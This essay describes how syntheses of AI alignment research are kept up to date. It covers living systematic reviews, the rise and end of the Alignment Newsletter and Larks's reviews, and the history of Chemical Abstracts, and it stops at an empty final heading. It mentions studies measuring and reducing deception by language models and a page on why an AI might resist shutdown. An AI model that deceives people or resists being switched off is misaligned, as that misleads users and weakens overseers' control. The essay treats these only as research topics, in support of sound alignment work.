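# How to keep syntheses of alignment research going without relying on one person

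## What is a cumulative synthesis of research, and why does it need upkeep?

A synthesis combines many studies on a question to work out what they show together. It is cumulative when its writers build each version on the last, adding new studies, correcting or removing old ones, and changing the conclusion if the evidence has changed. Researchers in medicine, chemistry, mathematics, climate science and particle physics maintain reference works in roughly this way. In AI alignment, one person or a small team has usually done this work, and several efforts stopped when the people responsible tired, changed jobs or lost funding.

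Alignment research is technical work that aims to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. In a typical project, researchers train a language model (a system that produces text, such as ChatGPT or Claude) to be more honest, test whether it misbehaves, or examine its internal workings.

A synthesis's curator is the person who decides what to include and how to describe it. How much readers have to take on the curator's word depends on the kind of synthesis.

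### Lists, abstracts, surveys and systematic reviews

A reader can use a list of papers to learn what work exists and where to find it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual project of the research firm Arb Research, arranges about 800 links by research agenda and briefly describes each agenda. Its authors spent about two hours on each entry and say they specialize in almost none of it. That is enough to help a newcomer find the right people to talk to, which is one of their aims, but far too little to establish whether a line of work succeeds. Lists can also be wrong about what exists. A commenter from AE Studio, one of the groups covered, complained that three of the group's outputs were listed with correct links but invented titles, which a language model probably produced. An editor could trace such an error with a provenance record, a log that links each statement to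 its source and to the person or program that entered it.

An abstracting service continuously lists and summarises a field's new publications. If two abstracts in the same issue contradict each other, readers have to resolve the contradiction themselves. Alignment has had similar but smaller services, such as the Alignment Newsletter.

A one-off survey goes further by interpreting the research it covers. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 50 existing tests of deception in language models by the kind of deception each one measures, and points out where tests are missing. It describes the field as it stood when the survey was finished, and nobody has committed to adding later tests.

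A systematic review is a synthesis whose authors decide and publish in advance how they will search for, select, appraise and combine studies. The standard guide is the handbook of Cochrane, the charity that pioneered the method in health care. Its opening chapter, *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), names bias as the main problem with ad hoc searching and selection. A systematic review reports what all the eligible evidence supports and how certain that is, and describes its steps in enough detail for someone else to check them.

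In a living systematic review, the team keeps searching, revising and republishing on a stated schedule. How often it does this is the update cadence. Akl, Khabsa and colleagues (2024), in *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, ask review teams to state the schedule for each step in advance, along with any plan for ending the updates. They ask for this because some published living reviews did not disclose whether updating had stopped, so readers could not tell a current review from an abandoned one. A team can prevent this confusion by publishing a retirement notice, which states that updates have ended and gives the date and the reason.

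### The steps, on one alignment question

Suppose a team wants to know whether extra training aimed at honesty makes language models deceive people less.

The synthesis starts with a protocol, a document that sets out the question, which studies will count, which measures of deception are acceptable, and how results will be combined. The team writes it before looking at those results because, as Lasserson and colleagues warn, prior knowledge of the evidence can shape the choices. A curator who remembers one dramatic finding could easily choose the measure that produced it as the main outcome. Of the 75 numbered items in Cochrane's expectations for conducting a review, 23 concern the protocol.

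Reviewers next search every place where eligible work might appear, recording each query and its date. They then screen the records they find, deciding which belong in the synthesis. In Cochrane reviews, at least two people screen independently, and Cochrane will not publish a review that one person proposes to do alone.

Extraction is copying a study's design and results into a structured record. One entry might cover *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), in which Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues had one model talk to another, for instance as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house whose true features only the seller knew. They used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to discourage deception over a whole conversation, and report 77.6% less deception than in other instruction-tuned models. Another entry might cover *Automated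 Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which AI agents developed training methods against ten failures, including deception. On its research blog, Anthropic gives the study's results as the fraction of the gap between baseline and perfect performance that a method closes.

In appraisal, the team judges how much to trust each result. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), a third study, shows why this takes work. Its experiments included training models from the Chinese Qwen family on data designed to induce honesty, with a general chat dataset called Alpaca as a control. Training on Alpaca also produced high honesty scores. The effect mostly vanished when the researchers had DeepSeek, another Chinese model, rewrite the Alpaca answers, so the original answers may have been shifting the models' values more broadly.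 A study without that control could credit its honesty data with an effect that ordinary chat data also produces. An appraiser would trust the automated-researchers result less for other reasons, which the paper lists. Its benchmarks are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

The last step is to combine the results. The 77.6% and the "gap closed" are both fractions of a distance to a perfect score, but they should not be averaged because they start from different baselines. Abdulhai and colleagues compare their trained model with other instruction-tuned models, whereas the Anthropic figure starts from that study's own baseline, on different tests. When results do not share a scale, a careful team compares them in words. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evidence on AI safety evaluation that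 follows the PRISMA reporting guidelines for systematic reviews, did this because its eight bodies of evidence were too different for a pooled estimate to mean much.

Nearly all of this work recurs. The table draws on *Updating a review* (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2024), another chapter of the Cochrane handbook.

| Step | First version | Each update |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Write and publish it | Amend it if the question or methods change, and explain why |
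| Search | Cover all sources from the start date | Search from the last date onward; go back to the start if the field has adopted new terms |
| Screening | All records | New records, and earlier ones left undecided |
| Extraction | All included studies | New studies, and corrections or retractions of old ones |
| Appraisal | All included studies | New studies, and old ones if the appraisal method changes |
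| Combination | The whole set | The whole set again, with the additions |

Teams publish an update even when they find no new studies, because readers need to know that someone has looked. The workload also tends to grow. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, a practical guide from the covid-19 pandemic, tells teams to expect more records to screen with each round. It also advises starting a living review only where the topic is a priority for decisions and the evidence is uncertain or changing quickly. Alignment seems to meet all of these criteria.

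### Why alignment evidence is hard to synthesise

Medical reviewers can rely on journals, and on databases that index them and carry notices of corrections and retractions. Much alignment work appears instead as preprints (papers posted before journal review), company reports and forum posts. To cover a single year, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* processed every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter, which yielded more than 2,000 raw links. The same study can appear in two places, as the Anthropic one did, and a careless team will count it twice. Company reports also raise the problem of conflicts of interest, which are financial, employment or personal ties that could bias a curator's judgement. A curator has one if their salary or grant comes from a company that the evidence concerns.

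A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, and research on that model then expires with it, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues. The best count comes from medicine. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,931 mentions of language models in biomedical abstracts. In 42% of them, the model was already gone when the paper came out or was due to go within two years. Models can disappear even sooner. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models its study originally named were gone when rechecked, including four from the main results table that were gone only a month after the measurements.

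Models with downloadable weights mostly avoid this problem, because anyone with enough computing power can keep a copy. Abdulhai and colleagues tested both kinds of model. Their work on Meta's Llama models should stay repeatable, but the list that Wolfrath and colleagues compiled gave GPT-3.5-turbo a scheduled retirement date of 23 October 2026. Withdrawing a model does not make an old finding false, but a curator then has to record the exact version, say that nobody can now rerun the test, and decide how much the result bears on newer models. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* proposes to address that last question by repeating full safety experiments whenever a leading company releases a model. One commenter replied that much research may go stale because it was not very interesting, and that the field is already good at choosing what to keep testing. That may be true,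 but it is hard to check without a synthesis.

Measures differ too, sometimes enough to reverse a conclusion. Suppose the house in the earlier example really has a garage, and an honest remark from the seller raises the buyer's confidence in this from 50% to 90%. Deceptive regret, an existing measure that Abdulhai and colleagues tested, is based on how far the listener's belief moved, so the honest remark gets a "deception" score of 0.4. Their own measure, belief misalignment, is the distance between the listener's belief and the truth, which falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A review that treated the two measures as interchangeable would mix honest remarks with deceptive ones.

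The gap is wider across the field. Shi and colleagues found that all 50 of their benchmarks test fabrication, meaning false content, while only 18% test omission and three touch on statements that are true but misleading. They also describe separate research communities that use incompatible terms. So "this training reduces deception" usually means that it reduces fabrication, and writers of a synthesis have to state this, or readers will assume that the training reduces other kinds of deception too.

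Independent replications are uncommon in mainstream AI and the incentives to break published results are weak, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which argues that alignment needs a stricter habit of checking results because false reassurance could be catastrophic. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 software engineering studies that used OpenAI models and had published their materials. Five were complete enough to run, and none reproduced fully. The evidence for alignment is thinner and more anecdotal. In *zroe1's shortform*, LessWrong user zroe1 reported finding that a well-received paper was mostly false and owed its good statistics to one very specific evaluation setup. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* sets out how a new group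 would choose papers to repeat, based partly on how much other research depends on each paper and how likely it seems to fail.

A failed replication does not settle whether a result is correct either, because someone still has to judge whether the original or the replication is wrong. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that Faraday, an AI agent, failed to replicate several papers whose original results its developers trust.

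### Why upkeep goes unpaid

Anyone can read a free synthesis, and one reader's use takes nothing from another's. This makes it valuable but hard to fund. Suppose 400 researchers each save 30 hours a year by consulting one, for a total of 12,000 hours. Three full-time staff could maintain it in about 5,000 hours a year, so the field would save about 7,000 hours overall. But each researcher saves the same 30 hours with or without contributing, and none of them would work 5,000 hours to save 30. If everyone waits for someone else to contribute, the updates stop. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

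Charging for access brings in money but shuts some readers out. A large funder can also pay for upkeep, if it cares about the whole field's savings and not just its own. The *Shallow review* has this kind of support from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Upkeep most needs core funding, which pays for ongoing staff and systems rather than a single project. A project grant suits a first edition, since there is something new to show at the end. Cumpston and Flemyng note that a living review takes "considerable resources", and those costs continue for as long as the review is maintained.

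Free-riding may not fully explain the shortage. In the discussion under zroe1's post, one reader said, without promising, that they would probably give at least $100,000 in a year to an organisation that replicated important safety papers, if a competent one existed. The offer was for replication rather than upkeep, but it suggests that part of the shortage comes from a lack of organisations to fund.

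Career incentives also discourage upkeep. Scientific publishing favours novel and positive findings over replications and negative results, a complaint that *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) makes in the field of building research. Updates to a synthesis are at an even greater disadvantage, because three months of work may only add four rows to a table and leave the conclusion unchanged. Readers benefit a good deal from learning that the conclusion held, but a hiring committee will probably prefer a new method.

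### Depending on a single curator

Work that neither the market nor the career ladder rewards tends to fall to whoever happens to care about it. A synthesis depends on a single curator when one person has something it cannot continue without. This may be unwritten judgement about which papers matter and whose results to doubt, or the passwords to the website, mailing list and database. It may be a relationship with the funder, if the grant officer trusts that person and has never met the rest of the team. It may also be motivation, if others could do the work but nobody else wants to.

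A synthesis with a team of five still depends on one person if only that person can get the grant renewed. Cochrane's rule against solo reviews guards against one person's errors of judgement, but it doesn't ensure that anyone else has the passwords or can secure funding. Sharing the accounts takes an afternoon. Written inclusion criteria and a second screener let a successor make similar decisions, and a funder can sign its agreement with an organisation instead of an individual. Motivation is the hardest to hand over, because few people would take over the job without a salary from someone who read dozens of papers a month for pleasure.

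## What has happened to syntheses of alignment research so far?

Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in 2018, as a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote most of it until it stopped in 2022. It is the best-documented case of an alignment synthesis that depended on one person, because Shah published the hours he spent on it, its reader numbers and his doubts about continuing. Other projects are less well documented, and it is unclear whether some of them have ended.

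When Shah began, the field was small enough that one diligent reader could hope to keep up with it. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) counted articles on the Alignment Forum and arXiv, and found that the number per year grew from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022, which one person could hardly keep up with.

### The Alignment Newsletter

The newsletter grew out of a seminar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research group, where someone proposed that members take turns finding new papers and sending them round. Shah was already collecting and summarising papers for his own use, so he offered to do it for everyone. He tried the format inside CHAI for nearly two months and sent the first public issue on 9 April 2018, to himself and one test recipient. By the time of his *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective* (2019), he had 889 subscribers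 and two additional writers, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks. He guessed that safety researchers could account for at most 100 to 200 of those subscribers, and he was not sure who the rest were.

Shah suggested that people think of him as maintaining a large spreadsheet of alignment papers and sending out a weekly list of changes to it. A script built the newsletter from the spreadsheet. Most entries had a summary, and many had an opinion. Shah considered the opinions the key feature, since authors tend to think well of their own work and an outsider can put it in context. But he kept strong criticism of particular papers out of the newsletter and raised his disagreements in forum threads, emails and conversations, so the newsletter gave readers only part of what they needed to judge how far to trust a result.

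Shah also searched for papers informally, through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a free site for sorting new preprints. By early 2019 Arxiv Sanity, his main source of academic papers, had more or less stopped working for him, and he was asking readers for alternatives.

Each issue took about 15 hours of Shah's time, and 15 to 20 hours in total once Ngo and Hendrycks were helping. At first he would have done much of the reading anyway, so the newsletter added only four or five hours a week. After a year it added eight to ten, although his total hours had not changed, because as he became less new to the field he wanted to read fewer papers for his own benefit. He estimated that the first year's work took 700 to 800 hours. He would not otherwise have spent 300 to 400 of those, which was comparable to the time for two of his research projects combined.

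Shah got little feedback on whether the newsletter was worth his time. Apart from one colleague, someone commented on the content about once every three or four weeks. When he asked, one reader said that without the newsletter they would not know how to find all the relevant new work. Shah was also slightly worried that people might become too confident in an idea because everyone had read it in the same place. He thought this unlikely, since each issue covered so much.

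He had already thought about stopping before launch, and privately committed to at least six months, and later to a rolling three months, as long as other people still found the newsletter valuable. He did this partly out of consideration for others, because an abandoned synthesis can make it harder for the next one to attract readers. If several alignment newsletters had already fizzled out, he argued, readers would have expected his to fail and would not have subscribed.

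By August 2019 the newsletter was coming out every two weeks. In *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*, Shah (2019) explained that he had a backlog of more than 100 articles. More work was appearing, his other projects seemed more important, and reading papers had become less useful to him. He had also developed views of his own, and thought he had become worse at seeing a post as its author did. He asked for writers who would probably contribute at least 20 summaries, four of them in the first month, and said he could probably get a grant to pay them.

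The response was good. A month later, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced eight active summarisers, a formal application process, and optional pay for everyone who helped, though CHAI did not name a funder. Georg Arndt took over publishing. The newsletter returned to a weekly schedule, and Shah spent less time on it.

The recovery didn't last. In the *Alignment newsletter three year retrospective* of April 2021, Shah reported 2,443 subscribers and nine people besides himself who could in theory contribute. More than half of them no longer wrote summaries and the others did so only occasionally, so he was again writing most of the content. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry put readership at over 2,600 by early 2022, with Shah still the main writer.

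A gap of some months followed. Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022), the audio version of the next issue, came out on 5 July under the title "Sorry for the long hiatus!" Shah told readers that he had been very busy and was also a bit tired of writing the newsletter. He meant to start again but could not promise a weekly issue. The July issue had no research summaries, only announcements and job advertisements whose deadlines had not passed.

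The next issue, 173, was the last. The *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* released its recording on 21 July 2022. The issue's lead items were papers on language models from DeepMind, where Shah worked by then. Shah's index page, *Alignment Newsletter*, ends with issue 173 and lists no closing announcement, and in November 2025 it still described the newsletter as weekly. A newsletter can easily stop without notice when the person running it works alone and intends to come back, because the project doesn't end on any particular day.

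### Why paying contributors did not end the dependence

Part of the answer is that Shah delegated the small jobs. In 2019 he estimated that assembling and sending an issue took him half an hour, about 3% of the 15 to 20 hours each issue needed. Arndt took over that work, later with Sawyer Bernath of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Robert Miles recorded the podcast, and Xiaohu Zhu translated issues into Mandarin. All of these jobs required someone to write the issue first.

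Shah's 2019 call brought in six contributors, who wrote summaries for limited stints. If each had written the minimum of 20, they would have produced 120, roughly enough to clear the existing backlog once. Shah wrote that most of them contributed a fair number of good summaries before effectively leaving, and that he had expected to need new people periodically. He therefore had to keep recruiting and training contributors, and when he stopped recruiting, the supply ran down within two years.

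Shah chose to stop the programme even though he considered it a success and found contributors even easier to train than he had expected. His views on alignment had settled, and he now covered fewer articles at greater length, choosing them partly by how well they fitted his own understanding. Extra writers are much less useful for one person's account of what matters than for a publication that tries to cover everything. He warned that other researchers would probably pick quite different articles, that nobody should treat inclusion as an evaluation of the work, and that the newsletter had become a worse source for an overview of the field.

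So this history is weak evidence against paying people. The money paid for summaries, which were delivered, but nobody used it to create a job for an editor who would choose articles, find writers and carry on after Shah. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum once suggested a similar role, saying that editing the newsletter could be, or could soon become, a full-time job funded by a grant or subscriptions. They preferred a small independent publisher so that readers would worry less about spin from DeepMind or any other employer. All 173 issues in the index appeared under Shah's name.

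It is unclear how much an editor would have helped, since some people may have subscribed for Shah's opinions. A successor could have kept the spreadsheet complete without being able to supply those opinions.

Two other newsletters show how an organisation can help. The research institute Rethink Priorities published regular summaries of posts from the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. In *Hiatus EA and LW post summaries*, their writer announced that they were moving to a new job managing AI governance research at the same institute. The summaries would pause for about four to six months while Rethink Priorities reconsidered the format and hired someone to run them. The mailing list and podcast channel would remain. It is unclear what came of the plan, but there was at least a job someone else could take, and subscribers knew why the emails had stopped.

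The second is the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, which reached issue 86 on 24 November 2026 and was appearing every two weeks that autumn. Hendrycks, one of Shah's first two contributors, now shares the byline with a colleague, Laura Hiscott, and with the Center itself. The newsletter has the continuity that the Alignment Newsletter lacked, but it assumes no technical background, and its recent headlines concern Anthropic's stock market listing, the US midterm elections and AI-driven hacking. A researcher would need another source to find out whether a training method works.

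### Larks's annual reviews

Shah used to advise readers who wanted a yearly overview to start with the literature review by Larks, a pseudonymous forum user, and then look up the most interesting papers in Shah's own spreadsheet. Larks had written these reviews for donors every year since 2016. Larks judged each AI safety organisation's output for the year, compared it with the organisation's budget, and looked at its financial reserves to see how urgently it needed money, a role Larks likened to that of a securities analyst.

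The 2021 edition covered the organisations one at a time, with a few sentences on each paper and often a verdict. Larks was more willing than Shah to criticise. For example, the researcher Andrew Critch argued in an essay that competition could force AI companies to sacrifice alignment and end in human extinction. Larks replied that, under standard economics, intense competition should benefit consumers, and that the essay did not really explain how competition would lead to extinction. This is closer to appraisal than anything the newsletter set out to do, though it was one person's judgement and no second reader checked it.

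The financial half depended on what organisations were willing or able to disclose. The Centre for the Governance of AI had about $3.5 million in cash, enough for two or three years. Larks could give no figures for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, because the university had apparently banned it from fundraising and the institute could not share them.

On 30 August 2022, Larks announced in *Larks's Quick takes* (Larks, 2022) that the reviews would probably stop after six years, so that anyone who wanted to could take over. The reviews took a lot of time and Larks was busy. Larks also had many conflicts of interest by then, some of them confidential, and had told readers of the 2021 edition to assume a conflict with every organisation in it.

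Another reason was that small donors needed the reviews less, because large donors now funded much of the field. A small donor who gave to a big organisation that the large donors supported would mostly be replacing the large donors' money, and one who gave to a big organisation that the large donors had turned down was probably making a mistake. If an organisation was too small for the large donors to have heard of, Larks probably could not help either.

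This is the closest any of the one-person projects came to a proper retirement notice. It gave a date and reasons, and it appeared months before readers would have expected the next edition. The last Alignment Newsletter had come out less than six weeks earlier, so the field lost its main weekly and yearly summaries in mid-2022, as annual output passed 400 articles.

Nobody continued the reviews under the same name. Larks later recalled that they had taken a huge and somewhat painful amount of work, with little sign of how many people they had helped. Posts that took much less effort had received just as many votes. Someone from Manifund, a funding platform, then offered to pay for the past reviews and to commission new ones for 2022 and 2023, but the person who knew how to do the work had already left.

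### The Shallow Review

In 2023 Gavin Leech and colleagues published *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, which referred to "the late Larks reviews" and continued part of their work. The team organised the field by research agenda, estimated each agenda's funding and full-time staff as a rough guide to its size, and asked readers to report mistakes. Directing donations was not their main aim. Editions followed in 2024 and 2025. Arb Research produced the 2025 edition with funding from Coefficient Giving.

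The review has had three editions in three years, a good record for this field, and its shallowness probably helps. The 2025 edition has roughly 80 entries with outputs listed under them. At about two hours each, the entries took around 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time work for one person. That is around a fifth of the hours that Shah spent on his first year. It excludes building the software, collecting the links and editing the whole, so the true total is higher, perhaps much higher.

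Those hours give readers a map of who is working on what. The team also records agendas that did not succeed, which most lists omit. But the team says it mainly captures work that is already clear enough to appear in a paper, and it relies only on public information. It does not extract results or compare findings across studies. Errors get through, including the invented titles that a reader from AE Studio found.

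The Shallow Review is easier for someone else to take over than either of its predecessors. The team publishes the links and agendas as a spreadsheet, and the data and processing code in a public repository. If Leech and Arb lost interest, somebody else could start from the existing categories and rerun the collection, although they would still have to use their own judgement for each entry. They would also need a funder. Coefficient Giving is the only funder the team names for the 2025 edition, and a yearly project can lose its only grant between editions without anyone noticing for months.

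After the 2025 edition, a commenter offered to help with future presentations and suggested keeping alumni of PIBBSS, a research fellowship, on standby as contributors. One of the team replied that they were thinking of making the review real-time instead of annual, and would talk once they had recovered. It is unclear whether they have gone any further. With a real-time review, the team would have no rest between editions and would need core funding.

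### A bibliography and two explanatory sites

Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database in December 2020. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.) They collected research on making such systems safe, partly to help donors compare organisations and partly so that later projects, possibly including a living review of the field, could build on it. Few other early alignment projects were designed as the first stage of a synthesis. It is unclear who, if anyone, has maintained the database since, and nobody has built a living review of alignment as a whole from it.

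An organization can publish a synthesis without making anyone responsible for updating it, and readers may not notice when it goes out of date. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with paid staff, published a map of research topics in value alignment. Some years later, a reader who found it useful spent half an hour looking for a newer version and found nothing more recent than the accompanying document, which was last changed in January 2017.

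Arbital was a more ambitious attempt by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, and the programmer Alexei Andreev to build a successor to Wikipedia that would explain difficult subjects at the reader's own level. Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on alignment. The project ended in 2017. In a postmortem the next year, Andreev wrote that the team had changed direction more than once and struggled to attract regular users. The site stayed online but became slower and less reliable. In 2025 the LessWrong team, working with Yudkowsky's institute, moved its public pages to LessWrong.

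This saved the text, which many abandoned sites lose. But the pages mostly explain concepts and arguments, which age slowly. A page on why an AI might resist being switched off can be worth reading after eight years without an edit. Saving the text would do little for a page on which training methods reduce deception, because its answer would be badly out of date by then.

AISafety.info is also explanatory. Robert Miles started it as a collection of answers to common questions about AI risk, written by volunteers and some paid writers. It was still open to new contributors when the 2025 Shallow Review appeared. Because the site divides the subject into separate questions, a contributor can improve one answer without understanding the rest, so the writing, at least, doesn't have to depend on one person. But its readers are mainly newcomers, and answers for them seldom need to weigh one experiment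 against another.

### Projects with institutions behind them

Governments and universities have since started larger projects. The best known is the International AI Safety Report. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park backed the idea, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio became the report's chair. The British government hosts the secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Ninety-six experts contributed to the full edition, and 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated its advisory panel.

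A year was a long time to wait between editions, so the team published two shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025. The first covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second covered technical safeguards and risk management. A second full edition followed in February 2026.

The report covers general-purpose AI as a whole, including misuse, effects on jobs and many other risks. Alignment research appears mainly in the part on managing risk, where the writers describe training methods, monitoring and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and how well they work. The report therefore synthesizes some alignment evidence, and it had far more reviewers than any of the one-person projects. But a researcher choosing between two methods needs far more detail than the few pages a policymaker needs on whether current safeguards are reliable. The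 writers also select studies by expert judgement rather than by a search protocol published in advance, so an outsider cannot repeat the selection and see what it left out.

Despite its large team, the report still depends on one host government and on one chair, Bengio, who has held the role from the start. If he left, the secretariat could presumably find another well-known scientist, and it would still have its staff, writers and advisory panel. Losing the host would be harder to recover from, because the host provides the staff and the money.

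The AI Risk Repository comes from FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Peter Slattery and colleagues released it in August 2024. They searched systematically for existing classifications of AI risks, found 43, and extracted 777 risks from them into a public database. Later versions have more than doubled the number of risks. The repository comes closer to Cochrane's way of working than anything else described here, with a documented search, structured extraction and a source for each entry.

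The risk database covers what could go wrong. One of its categories is AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, so readers can find out who has described that danger and how. It does not record whether a particular training method makes the danger less likely. The database is therefore the more systematic of the two projects but covers less of the evidence about whether alignment methods succeed. It also depends on one academic group staying interested in the work and finding money for it.

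The table shows what has happened to past syntheses. "Unclear" in the last column means that the synthesis may not have stopped, or that nobody gave a reason for stopping.

| Project | Years | People | Funder | Cadence | Present state | Stated reason for any stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Newsletter | 2018–2022 | Shah, with up to nine contributors | Pay available from 2019; source not named | Weekly, at times fortnightly | No issue since July 2022; archive online | None for the final stop; busy and tired before the last two issues |
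| Larks's reviews | 2016–2021 | Larks | None named; written alongside a job | Annual | Ended | Time, conflicts of interest, less need among small donors |
| Forum post summaries | Unclear | One main writer at Rethink Priorities | Rethink Priorities | Regular | Unclear after the pause | Writer's new job |
| Shallow Review | 2023– | Leech and colleagues, Arb Research | Coefficient Giving (2025 edition) | Annual | Third edition published in 2025; real-time version under discussion then | No stop announced |
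| TAI Safety Bibliographic Database | 2020– | Riedel and Deibel | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Arbital | About 2015–2017 | Yudkowsky, Andreev and a small team | Unclear | Continuous | Ended; pages moved to LessWrong in 2025 | Too few regular users |
| AISafety.info | Early 2020s– | Miles, volunteers and some paid writers | Unclear | Continuous | Recruiting contributors in late 2025 | No stop announced |
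| International AI Safety Report | 2023– | Bengio as chair, about 100 experts, a secretariat | British government as host | About yearly, with shorter updates | Second full edition published in February 2026 | No stop announced |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 2024– | Slattery and colleagues, MIT FutureTech | Unclear | Periodic new versions | Expanded several times since launch | No stop announced |

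## How did chemistry and mathematics keep their abstracting services going?

William A. Noyes edited Chemical Abstracts for its first two years, 1907 and 1908, while working full-time, first as chief chemist at the US National Bureau of Standards and then as head of a university chemistry department. He was also secretary of the American Chemical Society, the professional body that published the journal. The journal depended on him about as heavily as the Alignment Newsletter depended on Shah. But the Society owned the journal, so when Noyes gave up the editorship in 1909, Austin Patterson took over. The Society still runs the service through a division called the Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS).

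Mathematicians have kept two abstracting services running for more than 80 years. Chemistry and mathematics have also each lost a major service, so we can look for what the surviving services had that the others lacked.

### Chemical Abstracts

According to the American Chemical Society's history *Chemical Abstracts Service*, the journal *Chemical Abstracts* grew out of abstracts of American papers that Arthur A. Noyes began printing in 1895 because he thought European publications neglected American chemists. His distant cousin William Noyes wanted a journal that covered everyone's work, and the Society's council approved one in 1906. William insisted on including applied chemistry, at a time when many academic chemists wanted applied chemists to form their own organisation. In England and Germany the two groups had separate abstract journals. Covering both probably helped the Society later,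 when it needed companies to pay.

In 1907, 129 volunteers wrote most of the journal's 12,000 or so abstracts, or about 80 to 90 each. Shah asked his contributors for 20. The number of volunteers peaked at more than 3,200 in the mid-1960s. Thirteen people wrote abstracts for more than 50 years. It is unclear what they got in return, apart from recognition.

The journal still needed someone to run it, and Evan J. Crane did so for 43 years. He joined in 1911, aged 22, became acting editor in 1915 and retired in 1958. Money was often so short that he paid for business travel out of his own small salary. He never exceeded the annual budget. In bad years he shortened the abstracts but still covered every paper and patent with new chemical information. Shah eventually chose depth over coverage. Crane's choice makes more sense for a reference work, since a reader can look up a paper with a thin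 abstract but may never hear of one the editor left out.

Crane also put a great deal of work into indexes. He did much of the first ten-year index himself, in 1916, and found that he needed a systematic way to name compounds. Without one, references to the same or related substances would be scattered through the volume.

Members' dues paid for the journal at first, and members received it free. In 1933 the Society added a small subscription charge. This worked until after the Second World War, when inflation and a rapid growth in publishing pushed up costs. The journal took 32 years to publish its first million abstracts, 18 to publish the second million and eight to publish the third. Income from dues depends on the number of members and how much they will pay, while the cost of abstracting rises with the number of papers published, so dues were bound to fall short eventually. For a while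 the Society asked industry to cover the deficit. In 1955 its board raised subscription prices so that the journal would break even. The board's chair, Ernest Volwiler, called it "a joint responsibility of the profession" and of the governments and companies with a direct stake in it.

The Society turned the journal into a division, CAS, in 1956, with Crane as its first director. When he retired two years later, three people shared his responsibilities. Dale Baker became director, Charles Bernier became editor, and Leonard Capell, the expert on naming compounds, became executive consultant. CAS had a staff of about 100 in the 1950s, so other people there must already have known much of what Crane knew. Baker then stayed for 28 years. A long tenure seems to do little harm if an owner can appoint the next person and the staff can teach them the job.

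### The Registry and the end of the volunteers

By the early 1960s, naming compounds had become a serious problem for CAS. Each time indexers recorded a compound, they copied out its structure by hand and named it, and they couldn't easily tell whether an earlier indexer had given it a different name. Harry Morgan of CAS solved this with an algorithm that turns a molecule's structure (its atoms and the bonds between them) into a unique, computer-readable record. If two chemists report the same substance under different names, the records match.

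In early 1965, CAS began using the system for everything it indexed, giving each substance a permanent number, such as 58-08-2 for caffeine. A drug might have a 70-character chemical name and several trade names, but it has only one Registry number, and researchers around the world came to rely on these numbers. The US government, mainly through the National Science Foundation, helped pay to develop the system, and CAS sold access to its output.

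Computers also let CAS announce new papers without waiting for full abstracts. From 1961 it published Chemical Titles, a computer-produced list that often reached subscribers before the journals did. It is unclear how long the full abstracts took.

Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS) started to phase out its volunteers in the mid-1960s, when their number peaked, and used the last of them in 1994. Its managers had decided that the older methods could not cope with the volume of new chemistry, and they wanted professional staff. CAS had 300 employees by 1965. Print brought in 95% of its revenue in 1975. In 2006, electronic services brought in 95%, and CAS added more than a million abstracts in a year for the first time.

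### The end of Chemisches Zentralblatt

Gustav Theodor Fechner founded Chemisches Zentralblatt, an older German rival to Chemical Abstracts, in 1830 and published 400 abstracts in the first year. The German Chemical Society ran it from 1897 until 1945, and it remained an important service until the Second World War.

After the war, *Chemisches Zentralblatt* had to operate in a divided Germany. The title page of *Chemisches Zentralblatt* (1969) lists as sponsors an academy of sciences and a chemical society from each of East and West Germany. The journal had two chief editors, Helga Völz and Christian Weiske, and an office on each side of the Berlin Wall. It closed at the end of that year because collecting and abstracting papers in many languages had become too expensive. It had published about two million abstracts in 140 years, while Chemical Abstracts had passed three million by about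 1965, in less than half the time.

It is hard to say how much the division of Germany contributed to the journal's closure. Two offices must have cost more than one, and neither government had much reason to rescue a journal it shared with the other. Language probably mattered too, since more chemists could read English and fewer needed German. A smaller service that published selected abstracts partly replaced the journal and lasted until 2016.

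### The Jahrbuch and its faster rival

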